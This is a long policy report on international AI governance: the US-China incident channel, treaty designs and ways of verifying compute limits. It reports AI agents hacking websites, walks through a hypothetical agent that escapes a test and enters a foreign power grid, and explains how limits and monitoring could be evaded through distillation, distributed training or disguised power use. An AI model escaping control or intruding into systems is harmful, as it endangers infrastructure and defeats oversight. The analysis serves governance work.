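A company that reports an incident may lose customers, face lawsuits and attract investigators. If it says nothing, it suffers those losses only if someone finds out. If the losses come to *R*, the chance of discovery is *d*, and a company caught hiding an incident pays an extra penalty *P*, then reporting is cheaper on average when *R* is less than *d*(*R* + *P*), or equivalently when *P* is greater than *R*(1 − *d*)/*d*. With losses of $10 million and a one-in-four chance of discovery, the extra penalty must exceed $30 million.

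This suggests that a regulator can encourage reporting in three ways. It can raise the penalty for concealment, make discovery more likely by protecting whistleblowers, or reduce the loss from reporting, as NASA's system does. Reducing the loss works well for near misses, where nobody has been hurt and learning from the incident matters more than punishing someone for it. It would be a mistake to do the same for serious harm, because a developer could then escape punishment for recklessness by confessing promptly.

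Companies also have a legitimate reason to delay disclosing a flaw publicly, because describing it before anyone has repaired it shows other attackers where to look. A confidential report to an authority avoids this problem if the authority can keep the report secret.

Governments also have reasons not to report incidents. A state that reports an intrusion reveals which of its systems are weak and how it detected the intrusion. A state that admits an AI agent from one of its companies was responsible may face demands for compensation. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing to its neighbours for two days, until a nuclear plant in Sweden detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others of a nuclear accident whose radiation could cross borders. Embarrassment probably helped bring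 about the convention, as did the fact that any country with a detector can measure fallout. An AI agent leaves no such trace, so a government could reasonably expect to stay silent without being found out.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University scholar called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

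Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports. When Xi visited Washington later that month, Xi and Trump agreed to hold another round in November and to open a channel for AI incidents.

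Both governments describe much the same deal but name it differently. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence, while the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and says both sides agreed to the term. More importantly, the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan notes. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has explained what notice each side owes the other. In talks before the summit, the American side proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would exclude many accidents and leave each government to judge the rest.

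Bessent gave the fullest American account of the channel on 10 November. According to The Straits Times, he said it would let the two countries alert each other directly to serious incidents and that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release. As of 17 November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

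The Shenzhen meeting of 18 and 19 November did not publicly settle those questions. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in that account. udn reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November, after the leaders had left.

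According to Bessent, the Shenzhen talks did produce an understanding on military AI. The Straits Times quotes him describing it both as a rule that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and as a rule that no major military operation should start without a human. A drone that selects and attacks a single truck without human involvement would break the first rule but probably not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how it would work. The understanding covers more than the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but is much less firm.

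Placing the dialogue within the trade talks helps it because Bessent and He have reason to meet often and have direct access to their leaders. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end the AI talks too, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that new American chip restrictions will test the relationship. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would prefer a standing body with regular meetings and a narrow subject, modeled on the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Arab News' *China, US hold annual maritime military safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that those talks took place in the same week as the Shenzhen summit. Political disputes can interrupt them too, as when China suspended them in 2022 after the Speaker of the U.S. House visited Taiwan.

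### What the nuclear hotline did not prevent

Berkowitz notes that some people compare the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up the link the next year. They chose text because it leaves less room for mistranslation and gives leaders time to think. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour.

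The Washington-Moscow hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. When American aircraft rushed towards a US Navy ship that Israel had attacked by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where they were going and why. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

But the hotline did not stop either side from doing what it wanted. President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and Soviet troops stayed for nine more years. The Soviet nuclear arsenal grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The hotline also did not help with the false alarm of September 1983, when Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided on his own that the report was wrong. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding about intentions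 if someone uses it before acting.

China has sometimes declined American calls during a crisis. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An emergency channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way if it depends on senior officials, so it would be safer to let duty officers exchange technical warnings without political permission.

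### An agent in another country's power grid

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A Chinese scholar quoted by aisafetychina warns that either side could mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack, and a text from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, makes the same point about cyber incidents in particular.

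Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and enters the control network of a Chinese power company. The power company notices commands that none of its staff sent. Chinese rules give operators of critical infrastructure an hour to report a serious incident, so officials in Beijing soon learn of the intrusion. They don't know whose agent it is, because the commands come from a rented server that the agent has taken over in a third country.

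The American developer may know even less. In July, the alert that led OpenAI to investigate came about eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Even once a developer notices an incident, no general federal law sets a deadline for telling the federal government, though a bill before Congress would allow seven days. The Chinese government could therefore have to decide how to respond long before the American government knew that anything had happened.

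Bessent has described warnings that each side sends about its own models, which work only if the country of origin already knows about the incident. In this case Beijing has to call first, and it has to ask a question rather than make an accusation. A Chinese duty officer could send the times of the commands, the server's address and the login details the intruder used, and American officials could then ask each frontier developer to search its records for them. A match would identify the agent without requiring China to describe its grid.

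Washington's reply should cover four things:

- whose agent it is and what task the developer had given it;
- which systems it reached and what it could change there;
- the flaws, passwords and hidden files that it used;
- the exact minute at which the developer will stop it.

If the activity in the grid stops at the scheduled minute, Chinese officials know that the Americans have found the right AI agent and can control it. They still don't know whether the intrusion was an accident, because a military hacker could also stop on schedule.

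A warning is stronger evidence of an accident when an attacker would be less likely to send one. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. If Washington would volunteer a warning after 80% of accidents but only 20% of attacks, a prompt call raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%. If Washington would call just as often after an attack, to disguise the attack as an accident, the probability stays at 50%. The list of flaws, passwords and hidden files is therefore the most convincing part of the reply, because an attacker who handed over a complete list would lose the access it had gained.

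This is also the part Washington would least like to send, because American power companies may run the same control software and a description of the flaw would show China how to get into their networks. Officials could first ask the manufacturer to issue a repair, but that might take days. Or they could hand over the passwords and files at once and withhold the description of the flaw, which would be less convincing but much safer.

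Some versions of this case have no good answer yet. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, its developer has no record of the run and cannot stop it. China would have to find whoever is running the agent and might need to call the country where the server is located, the country where the user lives, or both. If the power company is in Kenya instead of China, the US-China channel would not help, and Kenyan officials would probably have to reach Washington through ordinary diplomacy or write to the developer's customer service.

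Expectations for the channel are modest. Samm Sacks of New America, a policy institute in Washington, told ThePrint that a way for the two sides to share observations and jointly monitor incidents would be an important start. The scholar in aisafetychina's account considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes that the two countries agree on terminology and run joint or parallel exercises on scenarios of this kind. An exercise is inexpensive, commits neither side to anything, and would quickly show whether anyone responds when the channel is used.

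## Treaties, inspection agencies and verification

A warning channel is useful even if neither government limits its own AI. An agreement to limit AI requires more, because each government would want to know whether the others were keeping it. Verification lets each party check whether the others are complying. In an assurance game, good verification could help governments reach an agreement as well as protect it.

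Most of the proposals borrow from institutions that governments built for nuclear energy and physics.

| Design | Model | What the parties would do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection agency | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Set common safety standards, inspect data centres and help members use AI |
| Chip agreement | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Sell advanced chips only to states that follow the agency's standards |
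| Joint laboratory | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Train the most advanced models together |
| Ban on superintelligence | Arms-control treaties | Stop large training runs everywhere until they are safe |

### An agency that inspects and a treaty that supplies chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts with national law. A developer planning a training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to notify its government and assess the risks before starting, protect the model from theft, and let outsiders test it before release. An International AI Agency would then turn these national rules into common standards and check that members applied them. Like the IAEA, it would help members benefit from the technology, which gives poorer states a reason to join.

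Belfield expects the agency to gain its powers slowly, starting with shared testing of models, then remote monitoring, and finally trial inspections of data centres. The IAEA grew the same way. It was founded in 1957, its first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came in the early 1970s. If an AI agency took as long, the models it was set up to inspect would be obsolete well before it finished negotiating access.

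In a 2023 proposal that Belfield discusses, Robert Trager and colleagues suggest an international body that would certify whole countries instead of inspecting individual companies, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. The body would need fewer inspectors and see fewer secrets, but it would rely on each government to catch violations by its own developers.

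Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would give states a reason to cooperate with the inspectors. Under the NPT, suppliers may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA's safeguards apply to it. Members of the chip agreement would likewise refuse to sell large numbers of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. A state could not easily stockpile chips, because each generation is out of date within a few years. The restriction would apply to only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips.

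The plan is weakest on China. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, but also presents the chip agreement as a way for China to regain access to chips by proving it complies. If China cannot join the agency, it has no way to prove its compliance. An agency without China would also leave out the country whose AI programme worries Washington most.

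### A shared laboratory

European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Belfield applies similar reasoning to AI. If costs keep rising, the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses, and only the richest companies and states could pay for it. Belfield therefore proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies that would gradually take over their separate frontier projects.

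Inspectors could watch one shared laboratory much more easily than a dozen separate ones, and its members would have less reason to race one another. But CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work, whereas an AI laboratory would have to keep its most capable models secret to prevent theft. The laboratory would also give a small group exclusive access to the strongest AI, which makes an AI-enabled coup easier. Belfield also puts agreements with adversaries last, after the partnership has absorbed its members' other projects, and by then China would have had years to build a rival.

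### A ban on building superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would stop the race to build superintelligence instead of managing it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so the treaty would limit AI training and chips. It counts chips in units of the H100, a widely used NVIDIA AI chip.

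| Activity | Amount | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, after seeing all the code and data |
| Training | Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| Owning linked AI chips | More than 16 H100s' worth | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

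The draft sets strict limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, three times what the draft allows, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴. The draft caps further training of these models so that nobody can make them much stronger, but it does not try to stop people from using them, since developers have published the weights of many of them.

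Each state would have 120 days to list its large groups of chips and move them into declared facilities. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. States would also have to stop research into better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

The treaty would make exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its technical body considers safe. Some of these could exceed the 10²⁴ limit under supervision. Companies could keep running existing models, and researchers could keep developing AI for particular uses such as drug discovery.

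Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead and creating surveillance powers that a government could abuse, and they see no political will for it yet. Someone who agrees with their figure of a 10% chance of extinction could reasonably accept these drawbacks, but there would be little reason to if the chance were 0.01%.

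One of their assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025 they judged existing models too weak for their use to pose much danger, so limits on training could suffice. They warned that if a developer trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would also have to control its use, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A year later OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyberattacks. That does not prove that Astra could cause a catastrophe, but a treaty signed now could hardly leave out how people use such models.

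### What a threshold means in chips and days

An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, though no chip runs at full speed all the time. If it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day, and a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 29,000 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish the run in 29 days, and 16 chips would need about five years.

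This is why the draft lets people own up to 16 chips without supervision. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident, and anyone who tried to cheat with that many would need years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years instead of five because they assume that the chips use less precise arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and sit idle less often.

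The larger problem is that a fixed threshold quickly goes out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year. The table applies this rate to a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train when the treaty begins.

| Years after the start | Operations needed | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
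| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 days | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 1 day | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 hours | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | 1 week |

After a little over four years, anyone could train, without reporting it, the model that the treaty was meant to prevent. A cheat with 16 chips who waited about 18 months for better methods before starting would finish after roughly two and a half years instead of five.

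The treaty's technical body could keep lowering the limits, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts research as well. If these restrictions cut the yearly gain from threefold to 20%, the limits would take about 25 years to erode as much as they otherwise would in four. The design depends on how well states can suppress ideas, and their record is poor. The draft's precedents include the American restriction on exporting strong encryption, which lasted until 1996. By then people outside the United States had been using PGP, an American encryption program, for about five years, because copies had spread over the internet.

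### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

A compute threshold can miss a dangerous model even if training methods do not improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several ways this can happen. A developer can improve a finished model with further training that typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. It can train a large model, keep it private, and use its answers to teach a smaller one that falls below the limit. Or it can let a model work longer on each question, which improves the answers without more training.

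The draft treaty would close some of these gaps. It limits further training separately, and it would make the large private model illegal. The second method is more of a problem for laws that regulate only the models a company sells. But neither the treaty nor these laws would limit how long an existing model can run to answer a question. A small model built for biology could also be dangerous while falling below all of these thresholds, and lowering a threshold enough to cover it would burden much harmless research.

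Belfield and Scher and colleagues accept that computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do. They would rather regulate capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. An inspector can estimate computing power in advance, so it is a reasonable trigger for closer examination. It is a weaker basis for a ban, because the ban would not cover a model just below the threshold.

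### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors first have to know where the AI chips are. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the production line. To find chips already in use, governments could check sales records, question the technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips.

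The chips could also help confirm their own location. A server sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the responding device is within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. An owner who can extract the secret key that identifies the chip could defeat the check, because another device could then reply from the right place while the chip is somewhere else.

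Counting the chips in declared facilities is easier. If a country registered 100,000 chips but secretly removed 1,000, inspectors who checked 300 serial numbers at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Cameras and seals could show whether anyone moved the remaining chips between visits.

Random checks cannot find unregistered chips. According to Scher and colleagues, a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think finding one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. This is a problem for their own threshold, because a hidden site with 1,000 chips could complete a banned run in a month. The same site would need about eight years to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶. The lower threshold offers more protection against dangerous models but is much harder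 to verify.

A cheat could also divide the work between many small sites. A hundred sites with 16 chips each could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they lost no time to communication. In practice they would lose some, because chips training one model have to keep exchanging results, but the losses are shrinking. Ansari describes one distributed project whose machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, and reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody knows whether the method will work at the largest scale.

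The draft treats chips that work together as one group wherever they are, so linking a hundred sites would break the rule. The links would be hard to detect. This is another reason to track chips from the factory, since the 1,600 chips would have to leave the supply chain at some point.

### Checking what the chips run

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know whether the owner is training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which the owner declares what every chip did, inspectors verify as much of the declaration as they can, and the owner then has to show that the unverified time is too short for a banned training run.

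That is much harder to show for a large data centre than for a small one. In 30 days, 1,000 chips provide 30,000 chip-days. If inspectors can verify 90% of them, the remaining 3,000 are about a tenth of what a run of 10²⁴ operations needs. A data centre with 100,000 chips provides 3 million chip-days in the same period. Even if inspectors verified 99% of them, the remaining 30,000 would be enough for a complete banned run.

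Inspectors could verify a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used after each one. Inspectors choose a stretch at random, repeat it on other machines and check whether the result matches. They would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

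One of the oldest objections to inspection is that it exposes secrets. The Soviet Union long refused on-site inspections of its weapons, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because they feared for their trade secrets. With AI, the risk is greater than lost profit, because inspectors from a rival state who learn a better way to train models may take home the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

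Some methods reveal much less. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so inspectors could give each group of chips fast internal cables and only a slow connection to everything else. The group could then run an existing model but not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would have to check the cables, but they would not need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart give groups of 128 chips as an example. Working alone, a group that size would need about 62 years to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ operations but under eight months to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, so the method would work well only for the higher threshold.

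Power use and network traffic can also help reveal AI training. Software trained on such measurements has recognised it with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but the data came from users who were not trying to hide anything. An owner could disguise a training run by varying its power use, and researchers have not systematically tested how well the software detects runs disguised this way.

### Inspectors and informants

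If a government suspects a hidden site, it can ask for a challenge inspection, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can. Under the draft treaty, the suspected state would have to open the site within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left in the meantime. No state would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Each inspection would need approval from both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

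With a day's notice, an operator could stop a training run and encrypt the files, but could not remove a thousand chips from a site under observation. Challenge inspections would therefore be better at finding illegal hardware than at proving how it had been used.

People who work on a secret project know what it has done. The draft would void any contract that forbade them to report a violation, let them report anonymously, and require states to offer asylum to them and their families. The IAEA's system doesn't protect informants in these ways. If a project employed 100 people and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 63%. The true chance could be much lower, because a determined government would choose loyal staff and watch their families. But the government would still be deterred by the risk that someone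 might report.

Inspectors could also interview researchers who had not come forward. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Foreign intelligence services would investigate if fifty of the best known stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

No single verification method is reliable, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) arranges the methods in six layers. Some are in the chips, some are around them and some depend on people. If each layer had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the layers are not fully independent. For example, a meter inside a registered chip and a sensor on the cable next to it would both miss an undeclared building.

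### What works now and what does not exist yet

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. The table arranges the main ones by what they would do.

| Task | Usable now | Needs more engineering | Needs research, or is only an idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating and counting chips | Site inspections, trade records, rough monitoring of power use | Chip registers, location checks by signal timing | Location hardware that resists tampering |
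| Checking what chips run | Cloud companies' billing records, recognition of training when owners cooperate | Recognition of training that owners try to disguise | Meters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Preventing forbidden use | Export controls, refusal of service by cloud companies | Limits on the size of chip clusters | Remote off-switches, chips that need several governments' approval |

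The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are mainly in the last column. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar features, and that enough of the new chips would take another four years to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a given capability would by then need less than 1/400 of the computation it needs today, so even accurate meters of computation could be a poor guide to capability.

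One faster option is a kind of secure add-on for existing chips, which Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test in under two years. They also argue that access can often substitute for technology. For example, an inspector who watches the cables inside a data centre does not need a meter in every chip. A treaty is therefore probably feasible with present methods if governments accept foreign inspectors in their most valuable buildings, but much less feasible if they insist on remote monitoring.

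Even well-designed hardware would be held by the state it was meant to monitor. Ansari argues that governments should not expect to make chips tamper-proof. A state with advanced laboratories could open and alter a chip, but it could hardly alter thousands without leaving evidence that inspectors could look for. A more serious danger is that someone could build a hidden weakness into every chip at the factory. China would have good reason to worry about this, since most of the supply chain is outside its control.

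Remote off-switches are the hardest measure to accept politically. The IAEA cannot shut down a member's reactor from Vienna, and few governments would buy hospital or banking computers that a foreign power could disable. Ansari mentions proposals to require approval from several governments before anyone could use such a switch, but nobody has worked out the details.

### What uranium and chips have in common

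*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that even the differences between the two technologies can be instructive, because they can show why a nuclear policy might fail for AI. Critics often cite these differences as a reason to reject the comparison.

AI most closely resembles nuclear technology in its dependence on a scarce input. Uranium must pass through an enrichment plant before it can be used in a bomb, and frontier AI needs advanced chips in large data centres. Enrichment plants and data centres both need expensive equipment that inspectors can find and count. Belfield notes that the chip trade is even more concentrated than the nuclear trade. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive nuclear goods under export controls, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one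 to three companies. This concentration may not last, since China is spending heavily to build its own chip industry.

| | Uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount needed for a dangerous result | Roughly constant, because physics sets it | Falls each year as training methods improve |
| Evidence of forbidden work | Radioactive particles that can remain for years | Almost none once the owner deletes the files |
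| Copying the result | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model in minutes |
| Main civilian users | Power companies, hospitals and laboratories | Businesses throughout the economy |

The first difference matters most. The IAEA can treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure does not shrink threefold every year. Tracking uranium therefore measures the danger directly, while the danger a given number of chips represents keeps changing. Because models are easy to copy, a treaty also has to succeed before anyone trains a dangerous model.

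Nuclear history also suggests when rivals agree to controls. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States offered to hand its atomic weapons to an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union refused. One of the studies Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible two decades later because both superpowers were by then vulnerable and wanted to keep other states from getting the bomb. China could see Belfield's chip agreement in much the same way as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, since the United States and its allies control the chip supply. The draft ban treats the two powers more equally, but it would require the United States to give up a lead that President Trump has said he means to keep.

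### What the IAEA has detected and what it could not stop

The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals. This works well for sites that governments declare. In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited declared sites in Iraq without detecting the secret weapons programme, which was discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, which lets inspectors look for undeclared material in states that accept it. An AI agency should have that power from the start.

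Intelligence from member governments has often helped the International Atomic Energy Agency find hidden sites, as it did with Iran's undeclared enrichment. The draft treaty relies on the same source. But an accused state can always say that its enemies invented the evidence, so inspectors still have to visit the site and judge for themselves.

North Korea shows that detecting a violation may not be enough to stop it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. The agency demanded a special inspection the next year, and North Korea refused. It left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy, but the agency could only report it to the UN Security Council, whose members could not agree on measures strong enough to stop the programme.

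Governments failed to use the 14 years between that discovery and the first test. With AI, they would have at most 29 days from the start of a training run before a hidden site of 1,000 chips reached a limit of 10²⁴ operations. An AI agency would need to find the site before the run began, and its members would need to decide in advance how to respond.

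## Participation, decision-making and enforcement

North Korea kept its nuclear programme because the governments that received the inspectors' findings could not agree on a strong enough response. An AI agreement would face the same problem unless its members settled, before the first violation, who has to join, how they decide, and what happens to a member that cheats.

Which countries have to join depends on the task. Two governments can run a warning channel. A limit on large training runs would need the countries that supply the chips, as well as the United States and China, which together have about nine-tenths of known supercomputing power. A rule on open-weight models would need nearly every country, because people can copy the models and run them anywhere. Most proposals therefore take one of three forms: one organisation for all countries, a small club of capable states, or a set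 of overlapping institutions.

### One organisation for every country

A universal organisation leaves no place outside the rules. If 190 countries limited training runs and three did not, a developer could build its data centre in one of the three, and people everywhere would share the risk. Universal membership would also give those people some say, through their governments, in rules that affect them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres made this case at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

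China is the most prominent supporter of a system centred on the UN. At the same conference, President Xi Jinping called for recognition of the UN's role and asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xinhua, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). He was evidently referring to American limits on chip exports. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make the argument at greater length in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They argue that no single country's rules can effectively constrain a technology that crosses borders so easily, and that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading. The second claim is doubtful because, although Chinese developers do publish strong models, Beijing would have little reason to protest against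 controls that had no effect.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to create it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of the month, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong. By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but a foreign ministry spokesman told Xinhua and other media that China was still working to put the organisation into operation.

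Russia's government accepted the agreement on 18 November, according to the broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so this may be only the date Russia's acceptance took effect. By the end of November, WAICO had a treaty, a host city and a membership list, but there was no public record that it had regulated anything.

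WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai, is open to all countries and independent of the UN. No G7 or EU country was among the first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. WAICO's announced work is mainly practical cooperation and training for developing countries, which could be valuable but would not restrain a frontier developer.

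The main weakness of a universal organisation is that the states with the most to give up can refuse to be bound, so it could have 193 members and still have no effective rule on frontier models. The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. The United States voted against appointing even a scientific panel that has no power to impose rules.

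### A club of capable states

Few countries can build frontier AI or make its chips, so a dozen governments might be enough to control most of the danger. They could negotiate faster than all 193 UN member states, and they could withhold chips or access to frontier AI from anyone who ignored their rules.

The nearest existing example is Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with a handful of countries. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 countries and the EU as members by June. On 15 November 2026, ten of its participants signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

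Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text with the State Department's summary. The signatories agree on what they need to protect:

- sensitive technologies, which include goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage;
- critical infrastructure, such as the ports, energy systems and communications networks on which the supply chains depend.

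The signatories call this protection "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department lists five proposed groups, one of them on security and resilience. The declaration contains no duty to test a model, no limit on training and no penalty. The signatories mention the misuse of sensitive technologies but are mostly concerned with theft, coercion and disruption. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs the initiative, said in June that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

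Pax Silica is therefore not a safety club. Its members hold some of the tools that a safety club would need, but their control of the chip supply is incomplete. Of the three companies that dominate that supply, only NVIDIA has its headquarters in one of the ten signatory states. TSMC is in Taiwan and ASML is in the Netherlands. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week.

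A club without China cannot limit Chinese training runs, except by making chips scarce. It also gives China a reason to build its own club. The State Department said when it launched Pax Silica that the aim was not to isolate any country. But when reporters asked about the November declaration, the Chinese spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A club that included both the United States and China would cover far more of the danger, but its members would share fewer interests, and shared interests were the reason for preferring a club.

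### Many institutions and no head

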